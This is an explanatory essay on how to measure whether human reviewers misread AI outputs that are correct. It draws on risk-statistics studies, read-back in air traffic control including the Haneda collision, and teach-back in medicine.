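# Measuring whether human reviewers correctly understand AI outputs that are themselves correct

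## What it means to misread a correct output

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an AI system and step in when something goes wrong. For example, a radiologist might check a scan that software has marked up, or an analyst might approve a summary that a language model wrote. European Union law requires human oversight for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Researchers who study oversight mostly ask whether reviewers notice the system's mistakes. But oversight can also fail when the output is correct and the reviewer misunderstands it.

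The text of the EU's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists correctly interpreting a system's output as a separate item among the things overseers must be able to do. They must also be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system (automation bias), override its output and stop the system.

Proposals for testing oversight are less suited to measuring whether people misread correct outputs. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect erroneous outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions. An overseer could do well on all these measures and still misunderstand the correct outputs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an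 Eye on AI*, come closer to measuring understanding. They treat monitoring as signal detection (telling a signal from background noise) and ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. But interpreting here means judging how likely and how serious a problem is, and a correct output contains no problem to judge.

### The heart-attack report

Suppose a model reviews the evidence on a drug and correctly reports that it lowers a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%, a relative reduction of 25%. The reviewer approves the report but believes that the drug prevents a heart attack in 25 of every 100 patients, when it does so in only 1.

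She has confused two ways of expressing the same benefit. The absolute risk reduction is the difference between 4% and 3%, or one percentage point. The relative risk reduction divides that difference by the starting risk of 4%, which gives 25%. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, a paper on teaching the distinction, gives the example of a fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1%. Both are relative reductions of 50%, but five times as many people benefit from the larger fall.

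Doctors sometimes misread correct statistics. In *Misleading communication of risk*, Gigerenzer, Wegwarth and Feufel (2010) report that 31% of 150 gynaecologists thought a "25% mortality reduction from breast cancer" through screening meant 25 or 250 fewer deaths per 1,000 women screened. The Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* gives the trial result behind the percentage: about four deaths per 1,000 women without screening and three with it, or one fewer.

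The gynaecologists saw only a phrase, with no starting risk, whereas the reviewer can see both the 4% and the 3%. This may help her less than one would hope. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, offered 1,519 Danes an imaginary drug against heart attacks and told half of them the starting risk. About 57% of those who knew it accepted the drug, against 58% of those who did not. The study measured whether people accepted the drug, not how they understood the figures, so it is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that printing the starting risk solves the problem.

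An output is correct if it is right by a standard that doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. The reviewer is the person who reads the output to approve it, reject it or act on it. A reviewer misreads a correct output when they think it states or implies something that it does not.

The definition includes the word "imply" because someone can understand everything on the page and still form a belief that the page does not support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes interviews with nine people without machine-learning training about charts explaining an AI system's credit decision. They generally understood what a chart showed but made mistakes about what it left out. One chart traced how an applicant's score would change if a single feature, such as the rate of on-time payments, went up or down. All nine tried to work out from the curves which features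 had mattered most to the current score, which that kind of chart cannot show. Nine is a small sample, but the pattern matters for any definition of misreading.

### Missed errors, disbelief and unread reports

Missing an AI error is a different failure, because there the output is wrong. If the model had wrongly written that the risk falls from 4% to 1%, a reviewer who let it through might still have understood the sentence. The remedies also differ. Warnings against trusting AI may help people catch errors, but they do little for someone who rightly trusts a report and misreads a number in it.

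Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people who delegate their reasoning to AI for long enough lose the ability to verify or correct the work, even if the outputs stay correct. They call this the capability–comprehension gap. It describes a decline in a person's abilities over time, whereas a misreading concerns one reader and one output, and can happen to an expert on her first day with the system.

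A reviewer who disbelieves a correct output can seem to have misread it. She may see that the report credits the drug with sparing 1 patient in 100 and think the trials behind it were too small to trust. Even if she is wrong about the trials, she has read the report correctly. But if a tester asks her how many patients the drug spares, she may answer with her own opinion and appear to have misunderstood. The tester has to ask what figure the report gives.

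Some people give wrong answers because they never read the report. *The impact of genetic counselling on risk perception in women* describes women at a clinic for people with a family history of breast cancer. The clinic had sent them literature containing the correct lifetime risk for the general population, but only 26% gave the right figure. The paper suggests that the women either did not read the material or did not retain it. A wrong answer alone does not show whether someone skipped the material, forgot it or misread it. Asking people to recall the exact percentage, a check that Sorensen and colleagues say they could have added to their study, would help identify those who did not read it. The heart-attack reviewer would pass this check because she remembers the "25%" exactly.

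### Why approval hides a misreading

An output can be right or wrong, and so can the reviewer's reading of it. That makes four cases.

| | Reading right | Reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | The reviewer knows what she is approving. | A misreading. If she approves, her decision looks correct. |
| **Output wrong** | She can catch the error, if she knows enough to spot it. | She may miss the error, or object to something that is not there. |

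The lower right cell includes some odd cases. Suppose a drug's true relative reduction is 25%, but the model wrongly writes that the drug spares 25 patients in 100. If the reviewer misreads this as a relative reduction of 25%, the two mistakes cancel out and her belief is true.

The usual scores credit a reviewer for approving correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. They take into account whether the output was correct (the row) but not whether she understood it (the column). The heart-attack reviewer approved a correct output, so she scores as accurate, and she would still do so if she misread every correct report in the same way.

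*EduPanel* (2026) studies an AI judge that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the AI's outputs and asked experts how much they agreed with each output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. These figures are useful for measuring error detection, but the other 90% of responses to correct outputs don't distinguish experts who understood the AI's judgement from any who accepted it while misunderstanding it.

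The disputed 10% could also include misreadings. A cardiologist who took the drug report to promise 25 patients spared in 100 would know that this is impossible when only 4 in 100 were going to have a heart attack. She would reject a correct report, and the score would record a false alarm. Ordinary oversight figures therefore include some misreadings, counted as false alarms, and these are more likely to come from reviewers who know enough to find the misread version absurd. A less knowledgeable reviewer who made the same mistake would approve the report, and the misreading would go unrecorded.

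Misreading a correct report can do harm even when the reviewer rightly approves it, because reviewers often go on to use what they have read. A doctor who thinks the drug spares 25 patients in 100 will recommend that her patients put up with side effects that a benefit of 1 in 100 would not justify. The misreading does no harm if the reviewer's signature is the last step and nobody relies on what she believes.

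### Measuring how often it happens

The misreading rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers misread, written P(misread | output correct).

Under this definition, a reviewer who reads none of the outputs has a misreading rate of zero, so anyone who publishes a misreading rate should also publish the share of outputs that reviewers did not read. The rate also depends on how finely one counts, since a long report contains hundreds of statements and almost everyone will get some detail wrong. It is sensible to decide beforehand which statements bear on the decision and to count only misreadings of those.

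Researchers cannot observe a misreading directly, so they need some check on the reviewer's understanding, and that check can be wrong. They describe its accuracy by its sensitivity, which is the share of misreadings it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of correct readings it passes.

If reviewers misread 120 of 1,000 correct outputs, a check with 80% sensitivity flags 96 of those misreadings. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 880 correct readings, which is 44. The 140 flags give an apparent misreading rate of 14%, but nearly a third of them are for reviewers who understood the output.

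To get back to the true rate, start from how the flags arise:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.09 / 0.75, which is 12%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and also works out when the uncorrected figure is too high or too low. With the check in the example, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true misreading rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

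The formula's denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the check separates misreadings from sound readings. If the check flags both equally often, J is zero and the results carry no information about the true rate. When J is small, the corrected rate is unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the check in the example flagged only 3% of readings, the corrected rate would be about minus 3%. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) take such a result to mean that the assumed sensitivity and specificity do not fit the data.

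They also give an example of how imprecise the correction can be when there is little validation data. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is based on only 32 people without HIV in an earlier study.

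A study of misreading would face the same difficulty. Suppose researchers estimated the check's sensitivity from 100 known misreadings and its specificity from 100 known sound readings. The 12% in the example would then have a 95% margin of about six points either way, and nearly all of the extra uncertainty would come from the specificity. Where misreadings are rare, most of the calibration effort should therefore go into readings known to be sound. Both estimates must also hold for the people and texts under study. A check calibrated on doctors reading drug summaries may perform quite differently with engineers reading code.

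Multiple-choice questions need another correction, because people can guess. If p is the share of right answers and each question has k options, the corrected score is

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options and 70% right answers, this comes to 60%. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains the reasoning, which assumes that a person either knows the answer or picks at random. A random guesser gets one question right for every three wrong, so the scorer takes off one point for every three wrong answers. If nobody leaves a question blank, dividing the result by the number of questions gives the formula above.

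Frary himself calls the model of guessing behind the correction simplistic, and it fits misreadings particularly badly because a misreader is not guessing. In an earlier paper, *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, Frary (1980) showed that misinformed people have lower expected scores than people who know nothing. If the heart-attack reviewer is asked how many patients in 100 the drug spares, with the options 1, 3, 4 and 25, she will choose 25 every time. If 12% of reviewers do that and the other 88% answer correctly, the correction lowers the 88% to 84%, which implies that 16% failed to understand when only 12% did. So the correction is better left off when one tempting wrong option draws most of the wrong answers.

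### What the standard has to settle

Measuring misreadings requires a way to establish which outputs are correct without relying on the reviewer's verdict or the model's own assurance. For the heart-attack report, the trial data and some arithmetic are enough. In other cases, the answer depends on which source is checked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One of them found that an AI comment was correct according to the main text, which gave a number as 281. A supplementary figure showed that this was a typo for 69281, so the comment was wrong according to the figure. Whoever sets the standard therefore has to decide in advance which source counts.

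Some outputs may have no such record. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, which leaves testers without a clear ground truth. Researchers can still ask whether a reviewer understood what an AI system wrote about the fairness of a hiring decision, but they cannot say which row of the table the case belongs in.

The standard must also establish what the output means. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents could have read the percentages as absolute reductions, because the wording was ambiguous. If the model had written only that the drug "cuts risk by 25%", the reviewer's reading would be natural and the misunderstanding would be largely due to the wording. Competent readers should therefore agree on what a statement means before anyone tests the reviewer on it, and statements they disagree about should not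 count towards the misreading rate.

The hardest thing to establish is how the reviewer understood the output. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines sensitivity and specificity in terms that presuppose cases whose true status is known with certainty, but no laboratory test can establish what a reviewer believed when she clicked "approve". In practice, researchers have to judge one sign of understanding by another, and there are four views about which sign to trust. The first is read-back, familiar from aviation, in which the reviewer repeats the message so that the sender can compare it with the original. The second is teach-back, used in medicine, in which people explain the message in their own words and anything they got wrong is explained again. The third is comprehension probes, which are questions whose right answers are fixed in advance.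 The fourth is behavioural proxies, which treat correct action on the output, such as accepting, overriding or pausing at the right moments, as the sign of understanding.

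## The case for reading the message back

Read-back has long been used in air traffic control, where pilots repeat the controller's instructions over the radio and a misunderstanding can kill people. Researchers have counted the errors since at least 1993.

Read-back also takes little time. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, analysed 51 hours of radio traffic from five American en route centres, which mainly handle aircraft between airports. Each aircraft exchanged about ten messages with a controller, which together took about 28 seconds of airtime, or under three seconds a message, including read-backs. Nobody has to write test questions or mark the answers, because the controller already knows what she said. A full read-back also covers the whole message, whereas a questioner finds only the misunderstandings she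 thought to ask about.

### From instruction to correction

In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017), the most common instruction is a change of radio frequency. For example, a controller might tell a pilot to contact Kansas City Center on 125.46. If the pilot doesn't answer, the controller knows the message may not have got through. Controllers in the recordings had to repeat 5.5% of the transmissions that contained instructions because the pilot did not respond at once.

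The pilot usually responds with "twenty-five forty-six" and the aircraft's call sign. A wrong digit shows that the pilot has misheard or forgotten part of the message, and a wrong call sign can show that another aircraft has accepted it. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) describes two flights of the same airline, 218 and 1018, approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the nearer one to land, and the other accepted the clearance.

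The read-back only helps if the controller listens to it and notices any errors, a step known as the hearback. In one tower recording, the controller told a pilot to turn right to a heading of 135 degrees and take off from runway 12. The pilot read back a heading of 120, apparently mixing up the two numbers. The controller missed the error and had to correct the aircraft's course later. When a controller notices an error, she repeats the instruction and the pilot reads it back again, so she can hear whether the pilot now has it right.

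Hospitals use the same procedure when a laboratory phones in an urgent result. The nurse or doctor writes the result down and reads it back to the caller.

### How often pilots and controllers get it wrong

Lennertz and Cardosi's team listened to ten hours of Kansas City air traffic communications from June 2016, in which controllers issued 1,169 clearances and instructions. Pilots read back nine of them wrongly, or 0.77%. Eight of the errors concerned a radio frequency and one concerned an altitude. Controllers corrected seven of the errors and missed two.

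The table shows these figures alongside earlier ones. Lennertz and colleagues cite the 1993 en route study for comparison, and Cardosi summarises the approach-control study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold.

| Recordings | Wrong read-backs | Share that controllers missed |
|---|---|---|
| En route centres, 1993 study | 0.76% of instructions | 11% |
| Approach control, 1993 study | Under 1% | About half |
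| Ten airport towers, Cardosi | 19 in 8,444 messages (0.2%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Kansas City, Lennertz and colleagues | 9 in 1,169 instructions (0.77%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

Pilots rarely read a message back wrongly, and the two en route figures are almost identical despite being more than twenty years apart. The figures for controllers are much less certain. Kansas City controllers missed two of nine errors, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. The figures are enough to conclude that controllers miss a good many wrong read-backs, but not that one group of controllers listens better than another.

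Pilots also made 28 requests for Kansas City controllers to repeat something, about three times the number of incorrect readbacks. Cardosi regards each request as an error averted. She also notes that some pilots who are unsure read back what they think they heard and hope the controller will catch any mistake. Given how many mistakes controllers miss, she advises pilots to ask instead.

### Why the published rates differ

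Prinzo and colleagues found far more errors than the studies in the table. Of 3,799 full or partial read-backs, 71% were faulty. But 67% of the read-backs only left something out, nearly always a standard word such as "point" in a radio frequency. If a pilot says "one one nine two five" for 119.25, the controller can still tell which frequency he means. Only 4.0% of the read-backs contained a substituted or transposed item, such as "two four zero" for "two three zero". The error rate is therefore 71% or 4%, depending on whether omissions count.

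Even 4.0% is five times the Kansas City rate. A small part of the gap comes from the denominators. Prinzo's team divided by the number of read-backs and Lennertz's team by the number of instructions, but dividing Prinzo's 151 faulty transmissions by all 4,261 messages still gives 3.5%. Lennertz's team counted an error only when the read-back changed a critical part of the instruction, which is probably a stricter test than Prinzo's coding scheme. The traffic also differed, since Prinzo's team asked for recordings with heavy concentrations of international flights, whereas the Kansas City sample mixed busy and quiet periods. The two reports do not give enough information to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

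The choice of denominator matters more in the tower study. Pilots there read back only 28% of messages in full and 37% in part. They answered most of the rest with something like "roger" or just a click of the microphone. The nineteen errors amount to 0.2% of all 8,444 messages, but about 0.35% of those that pilots read back at least partly. Nobody can tell how many of the pilots who said "roger" had misunderstood. Cardosi points out that pilots often have to skip the read-back when the frequency is congested.

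Cardosi also deliberately excluded one wrong read-back. A controller told a pilot who had just landed on runway 29 Right to cross 29 Left, and the pilot replied that he would cross 29 Right. Because he was already on 29 Right, Cardosi treated this as a slip of the tongue. She counted neither a read-back error nor a hearback error, although the controller had not corrected him. Her decision seems reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about what the pilot understood, which she could not determine from his words alone.

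### Long messages

In the 1993 en route study, messages with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. In the towers, message length made little difference, and pilots made no errors in reading back the longest messages, those with nine or more pieces. Cardosi suggests that they knew roughly what to expect, because much of what tower controllers tell pilots follows standard procedures.

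Expectation can also cause errors. One controller told a pilot to change runway and land on 16 Left. The pilot had been expecting 16 Right and read back 16 Right.

Prinzo and colleagues measured complexity more finely, by counting words and digits. "Contact Minneapolis Center 118.8" scores 6 on their scale, whereas Cardosi's 1993 study counted it as one or two pieces of information. Pilots completely and correctly read back 72% of messages that scored 3 or less, but fewer than 15% of those that scored 7 or more. Omissions accounted for nearly all of this decline. Complexity had no statistically significant effect on substitutions and transpositions, though these became more common when a message covered several topics, such as altitude, speed and route. The team recommended that controllers put no more than three topics in a transmission.

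A report from a language model can easily contain thirty statements. No reviewer will read them all back, so someone has to choose which ones the reviewer should repeat. Choosing them takes the same judgement as writing questions about the report, so read-back loses part of its advantage over questions.

### What a recording cannot show

The figures for missed read-backs look like a measure of how well the whole procedure works, but they cover only half of it. For read-back to catch a misunderstanding, the pilot has to say something wrong and the controller has to notice:

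sensitivity = P(wrong read-back | misunderstanding) × P(controller notices | wrong read-back)

The recordings can be used to estimate how often controllers notice a wrong read-back, such as seven in nine for Kansas City. They can't be used to estimate how often a misunderstanding leads to a wrong read-back, because a pilot who misunderstands an instruction but repeats it perfectly sounds exactly like one who understood it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all misunderstandings led to a wrong read-back and controllers noticed seven in nine of those. The procedure would then catch only 39% of misunderstandings. The true share leading to a wrong read-back could be nine in ten, since so many of the errors on the radio involve a misheard digit, but a study of recordings cannot establish that.

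The researchers may also have missed errors of this kind that appeared later in the flight. Cardosi's team analysed each tower frequency in one-hour samples and did not follow flights from one frequency to the next. If a pilot misunderstood the tower but made the resulting mistake after switching to another controller, her figures would not include it.

### Software that listens to read-backs

Controllers miss many wrong read-backs, so software could help by comparing each read-back with the instruction. It would have to recognize speech on a busy frequency, despite accents, static and pilots talking over each other.

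False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed errors, because wrong read-backs are rare. Suppose a monitor caught every wrong read-back and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Over the ten hours of Kansas City traffic, it would raise nine true alarms and about twelve false ones, and controllers might soon start ignoring it.

A monitor would also have to judge which errors matter, because one that gave a missing "point" the same weight as a wrong runway would be of little use, even if it detected both perfectly. Prinzo and her co-authors note that swapping digits can be more dangerous than leaving one out, and suggest that controllers may correct only the read-backs that could affect safety.

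Much of this is easier for written AI outputs, because the software has the original text and the reviewer can type her read-back, so the software does not have to decipher speech. It could bring hearback errors on exact figures close to zero. But reducing these errors improves only the second probability in the formula. It does not help detect when a reviewer has repeated the text correctly but misunderstood it.

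### The collision at Haneda

On 2 January 2024, an Airbus A350 landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport hit a coast guard Dash 8 that was stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, while all 379 on the Airbus escaped.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) gives the exchange between the tower and the coast guard crew. At 17:45:14 the controller told them, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5". A holding point is a place on a taxiway where aircraft wait before entering the runway, and by "number one" she meant they would be the first to take off. Four seconds later the first officer answered, "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you". The controller found no error in the read-back and saw the aircraft heading for C5.

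In the cockpit, the captain repeated "Number one" and "C5". At 17:45:25 he told the first officer to begin the checklist that crews carry out after receiving permission to enter the runway. The aircraft passed the holding point at 17:46:13 and stopped on the runway about half a minute later. The Airbus hit it at 17:47:27.

The captain, who survived, says the tower told him "Runway 34R, line up and wait, you are Number one", which would have let him enter the runway and wait there. He says it later cleared him for take-off. The published transcript contains neither clearance. Memories can change after a disaster, so his account alone would be weak evidence of what he believed at the time. The checklist is much better evidence, because he asked for it seven seconds after the first officer began the read-back.

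He also thought the controller was giving him priority, because his aircraft was carrying earthquake relief supplies and she had sent it to C5 while the aircraft ahead were going to C1. She had in fact chosen C5 so that he could take off after the Airbus had landed and before the next arrival.

The Japan Transport Safety Board describes both pilots at Haneda as having taken the instruction for permission to go onto the runway, so the case seems relevant to read-back even though it was the captain who misunderstood and the first officer who read the instruction back. The board's second interim report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), lists among the matters under analysis that the first officer read the instruction back correctly and then carried out the checklist. He died in the collision and cannot explain his actions. He may have shared the captain's belief, or said the right words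 and then deferred to a senior colleague.

When the captain repeated the instruction, he left out the crucial words, "holding point". If a stricter rule had required him to repeat the whole instruction, he might have noticed those words and caught the error. But shortened repetitions were ordinary in that cockpit, so this one would hardly have stood out. A few minutes earlier, when a controller sent the aircraft along taxiway L to holding point L4, both pilots had shortened this to "L, L4" without ill effect.

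Other defences failed too. According to FlightGlobal, the stop-bar lights at C5 were out of use for renovation work. A runway monitoring system displayed an alert from seven seconds after the aircraft passed the holding point until just after the collision, but the tower controllers did not register it. Read-back was not the only check that could have prevented the accident, but it was the one that worked as intended, and it gave the controller no hint that anything was wrong. Software comparing the first officer's words with the controller's would also have accepted the read-back.

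The Japan Transport Safety Board had still not determined the cause by its December 2025 report. It was examining the psychological factors that influenced the pilots' judgement and planned to hold public hearings. The government had already acted. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *羽田空港航空機衝突事故について* ("On the Haneda Airport aircraft collision") lists compulsory training in crew communication for all pilots, including private ones, from December 2025, and a renewed emphasis on basics such as reading back instructions. The training addresses communication between the two pilots, but more careful read-backs would have made no difference at Haneda, where the read-back was already correct.

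One accident cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the first probability in the formula is below one, even for professionals exchanging short messages in a standard vocabulary they use every day.

### Reading back an AI report

If the reviewer were asked to read back the report on the heart-attack drug, she would say that the drug lowers the ten-year risk from 4% to 3%, a relative reduction of 25%. Her figures would all match the report, but she would still believe that the drug spares 25 patients in 100 a heart attack. Like the captain, she would repeat the words correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from them.

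Read-back would catch her if she had mistaken the 3% for 1% or had never opened the report. It would also catch a dropped "not". It is much less likely to catch mistaken inferences. The people who tried to tell from a credit chart which features mattered most could have described every curve correctly, because their mistake was about something the chart didn't show.

AI reports also differ from messages to pilots in that they are usually written. A pilot has to catch a spoken message, and many of his errors come from mishearing or forgetting. A reviewer with the text in front of her can copy it without understanding it. Hiding the text would stop her from copying, but then she might fail because she had forgotten a figure that she had understood.

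Lennertz and colleagues made their recordings as a baseline before Kansas City introduced text messages between controllers and pilots. They describe text as immune to read-back and hearback errors, since the pilot acknowledges the message on the system and can refer back to it, but they add that a pilot can still misread it. Acknowledging a message this way is closer to a reviewer clicking "approve" than to a read-back.

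Read-back suits short items whose meaning is clear, such as a dose, an account number or the name of a file. Some software makes people type the name of a project before they delete it. This stops them from deleting the wrong project, but it doesn't help someone who has the right one and doesn't realise that its backups will be deleted too. Doctors see the same problem in patients who can state an instruction but not carry it out.

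## The case for explaining it back in one's own words

A patient who can repeat "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily" may still think it means two tablets a day. In teach-back, a pharmacist therefore asks him to describe in his own words what he will do tomorrow. He can't just repeat the label and has to work from what he thinks it means, so a misunderstanding has a good chance of coming out.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality strongly recommends asking patients to explain information back in their own words. According to *Tool*, its guide to the method, this is "the only way to know for sure" that they understood. Asking "Do you understand?" doesn't work, because some patients wrongly think they do and others are too embarrassed to say no.

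Teach-back can also expose mistakes that nobody thought to ask about. A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* recalled asking a man with diabetes, who was taking glipizide, to add a second drug, metformin. Three months later the man's blood sugar was still high because he thought he was supposed to stop the glipizide, though he could have answered any question about the metformin correctly.

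Even here, the doctor would have had to ask for the right explanation. If he had asked only about the new drug, the patient would have correctly said that he would take metformin twice a day. The doctor would have caught the mistake if he had asked the patient to list everything he would take the next day and noticed that the glipizide was missing.

### How clinicians do it

AHRQ advises clinicians to break the information into small pieces and check that the patient understands each one before moving on. The clinician explains a piece, then asks an open question, such as what the patient will tell their partner about the visit. If the answer is wrong, she explains the point differently and asks again until the patient can describe it correctly. Patients may look at a handout while they answer, since the aim isn't to test their memory, but they may not read it aloud. AHRQ warns that a patient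 who parrots the clinician's words may not have understood them.

A wrong answer counts against the explanation, not the patient. AHRQ suggests that clinicians say so openly, for example by telling the patient, in their own words, that the aim is to check whether the clinician explained things clearly. This is partly a matter of tact, because people who feel tested have a reason to hide their confusion. It also means that the clinician's next step after a wrong answer is to find a better explanation.

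In a variant called show-me, the patient demonstrates the action. A clinician might hand a patient some pills and ask him to show how he will take his blood thinner. AHRQ recommends this for new medicines and changed doses, because many patients can state a dose correctly but make mistakes when measuring it.

A researcher using teach-back to measure misreading needs to record the patient's first answer, before anyone explains anything again. The procedure ends when the patient gets it right, so recording only the final answers would miss almost all misunderstandings.

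### Two tablets twice daily

The best-known evidence for the gap between stating and showing comes from a study of drug labels that Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues published in 2006. They recruited 395 English-speaking patients from three clinics serving mostly people on low incomes, in Shreveport, Chicago and Jackson, Michigan. Interviewers showed each patient five labelled medicine bottles, asked "How would you take this medicine?" and recorded the answers word for word.

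In *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007), three doctors who knew nothing about the patients rated each answer right or wrong. A right answer had to give the dose, timing and duration accurately. The doctors disagreed on 147 of the 1,975 answers, which three other doctors and two behavioural scientists then reviewed independently and settled by majority vote. In total, 374 answers (19%) were marked wrong.

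Between 67.1% and 91.1% of patients understood each label. They did best on "Take one tablet by mouth once each day" and worst on "Take one teaspoon three times a day for seven days". MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* reports that 47% of patients misunderstood at least one of the five labels, and that many would have given a child a tablespoon of antibiotic instead of a teaspoon. Very few of the wrong answers came from patients who had not read the label. Lin reports that 5.8% came from patients who could not find the instructions and 3.2% from patients who admitted they could not read.

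For the cough remedy guaifenesin, the researchers added a show-me test. The label read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", and patients counted out a day's supply using sweets as pills. Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* reports that, among patients who read at or below the level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old, 70.7% stated the instruction correctly but only 34.7% counted out four pills. There were 75 patients in this group.

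If everyone who failed either test had misunderstood the label, that makes 49 of the 75 patients. The spoken answer caught only 22 of them, a sensitivity of 45%. This rough estimate is a little harsh, because someone might understand the label and then miscount the pills. But Wolf says the most common wrong answer was two pills a day, and he blames the awkward wording, not the patients' arithmetic. If people had been bad at adding, their answers would probably have been more scattered.

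Even among patients who read at the level of a fourteen-year-old or above, 20% failed to count out the right number.

The study complicates the case for teach-back, because "How would you take this medicine?" is the kind of open question that AHRQ recommends. Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don't Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006) suggests that teach-back may be inadequate to prevent mistakes. But it describes teach-back as asking patients to repeat the instructions, which AHRQ would call parroting. Patients could pass the study's question by reciting the label, since "two tablets twice a day" includes everything the markers wanted. The results show that an open question is not enough if the marker accepts the original wording as an answer. They don't show how many of the 27 patients who could state the instruction but not follow it would have failed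 a stricter teach-back.

Davis and several of her colleagues later tested other wordings. They showed 359 patients ten label instructions, and a panel marked the replies without knowing who had given them. Patients understood 53% of the instructions that gave an interval in hours, 61% of those that gave the number of times a day, such as "twice", and 89% of those that named parts of the day, such as the morning. Changing the wording removed most of the errors, which supports AHRQ's rule about where to put the blame. Patients with low literacy were still more likely to misunderstand the instructions.

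### Marking an explanation

The sender checks a read-back by comparing two strings of words, but someone checking a teach-back has to decide whether different words mean the same thing. People who use teach-back also don't agree on what they are looking for. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* notes that no standard definition exists and describes the method as a series of checks on what patients recall, whereas AHRQ says it isn't a memory test. So a report that 90% of people "passed teach-back" could mean that they remembered the message, repeated it or explained it.

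Even markers who share a definition will disagree about some answers. Researchers usually express their agreement as a kappa, which allows for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the drug-label study, all three doctors agreed on 1,828 answers. They split two to one on each of the other 147, so only one of the three possible pairs agreed. On average, a pair therefore agreed on 95% of answers. If each doctor marked about 19% of answers wrong, two of them would agree 69% of the time by chance (0.81² + 0.19²). Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.84.

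That is good agreement, but the labels were a single sentence long and the markers had a clear rule. The disputed answers made up 7% of the total, so a lenient panel and a harsh one could have produced error rates seven percentage points apart, a large gap when the final error rate was 19%. Longer messages will leave more room for dispute.

When markers disagree, researchers can tell that something is wrong, but they will miss an error hidden by a fluent paraphrase, because every marker will pass it. The reviewer of the heart-attack report might say, "It cuts the chance of a heart attack by a quarter, from four per cent to three." She has reworded the report accurately without having to say what the numbers mean in practice, and she may still believe that the drug prevents heart attacks in 25 of every 100 patients.

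The remedy is to ask for the message in a form that the report does not use. For example, the tester could say, "A colleague is thinking of giving this drug to 1,000 patients like these. Without using percentages, tell her what difference it would make." The answer is that about 10 fewer of them would have a heart attack over the next ten years. A reviewer who has confused the two kinds of risk reduction will say 250. The marking scheme might look like this:

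| Point | Sound reading | Misreading | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | About 10 fewer per 1,000, or 1 in 100 | 250 fewer per 1,000, or one patient in four | "A quarter fewer" |
| Period | Ten years | One year, or a lifetime | No period given |
| What the drug prevents | Heart attacks | Deaths | "It protects the heart" |
| Risk without the drug | About 40 per 1,000 | 250 per 1,000 | "Fairly low" |

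The last column is there because a vague answer is not necessarily wrong. "A quarter fewer" is true, but it fits both the sound reading and the misreading. If the marker passes it, she will miss misreadings, and if she fails it, she will mark down people who understood. She should ask a neutral follow-up, such as "How many of the 1,000 is that?", and mark the reply. She should not ask "So is that 10 or 250?", because that reveals the possible answers.

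The order of the questions matters too. If the tester first asked how many patients would have a heart attack without the drug and how many with it, the reviewer would work out 40 and 30 and probably see her mistake. She would then answer the question about the benefit correctly, even though she had misunderstood the benefit when she approved the report. So the tester should ask about the benefit first and the starting risk last.

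The marker shouldn't average the four rows. A reviewer who gets the period, the outcome and the starting risk right but thinks the drug spares 250 patients would still score 75%. A reviewer who got the benefit right but forgot the period would get the same score and serve patients better. If the decision to prescribe depends on the size of the benefit, an error in that row should count as a misreading, whatever else the reviewer gets right.

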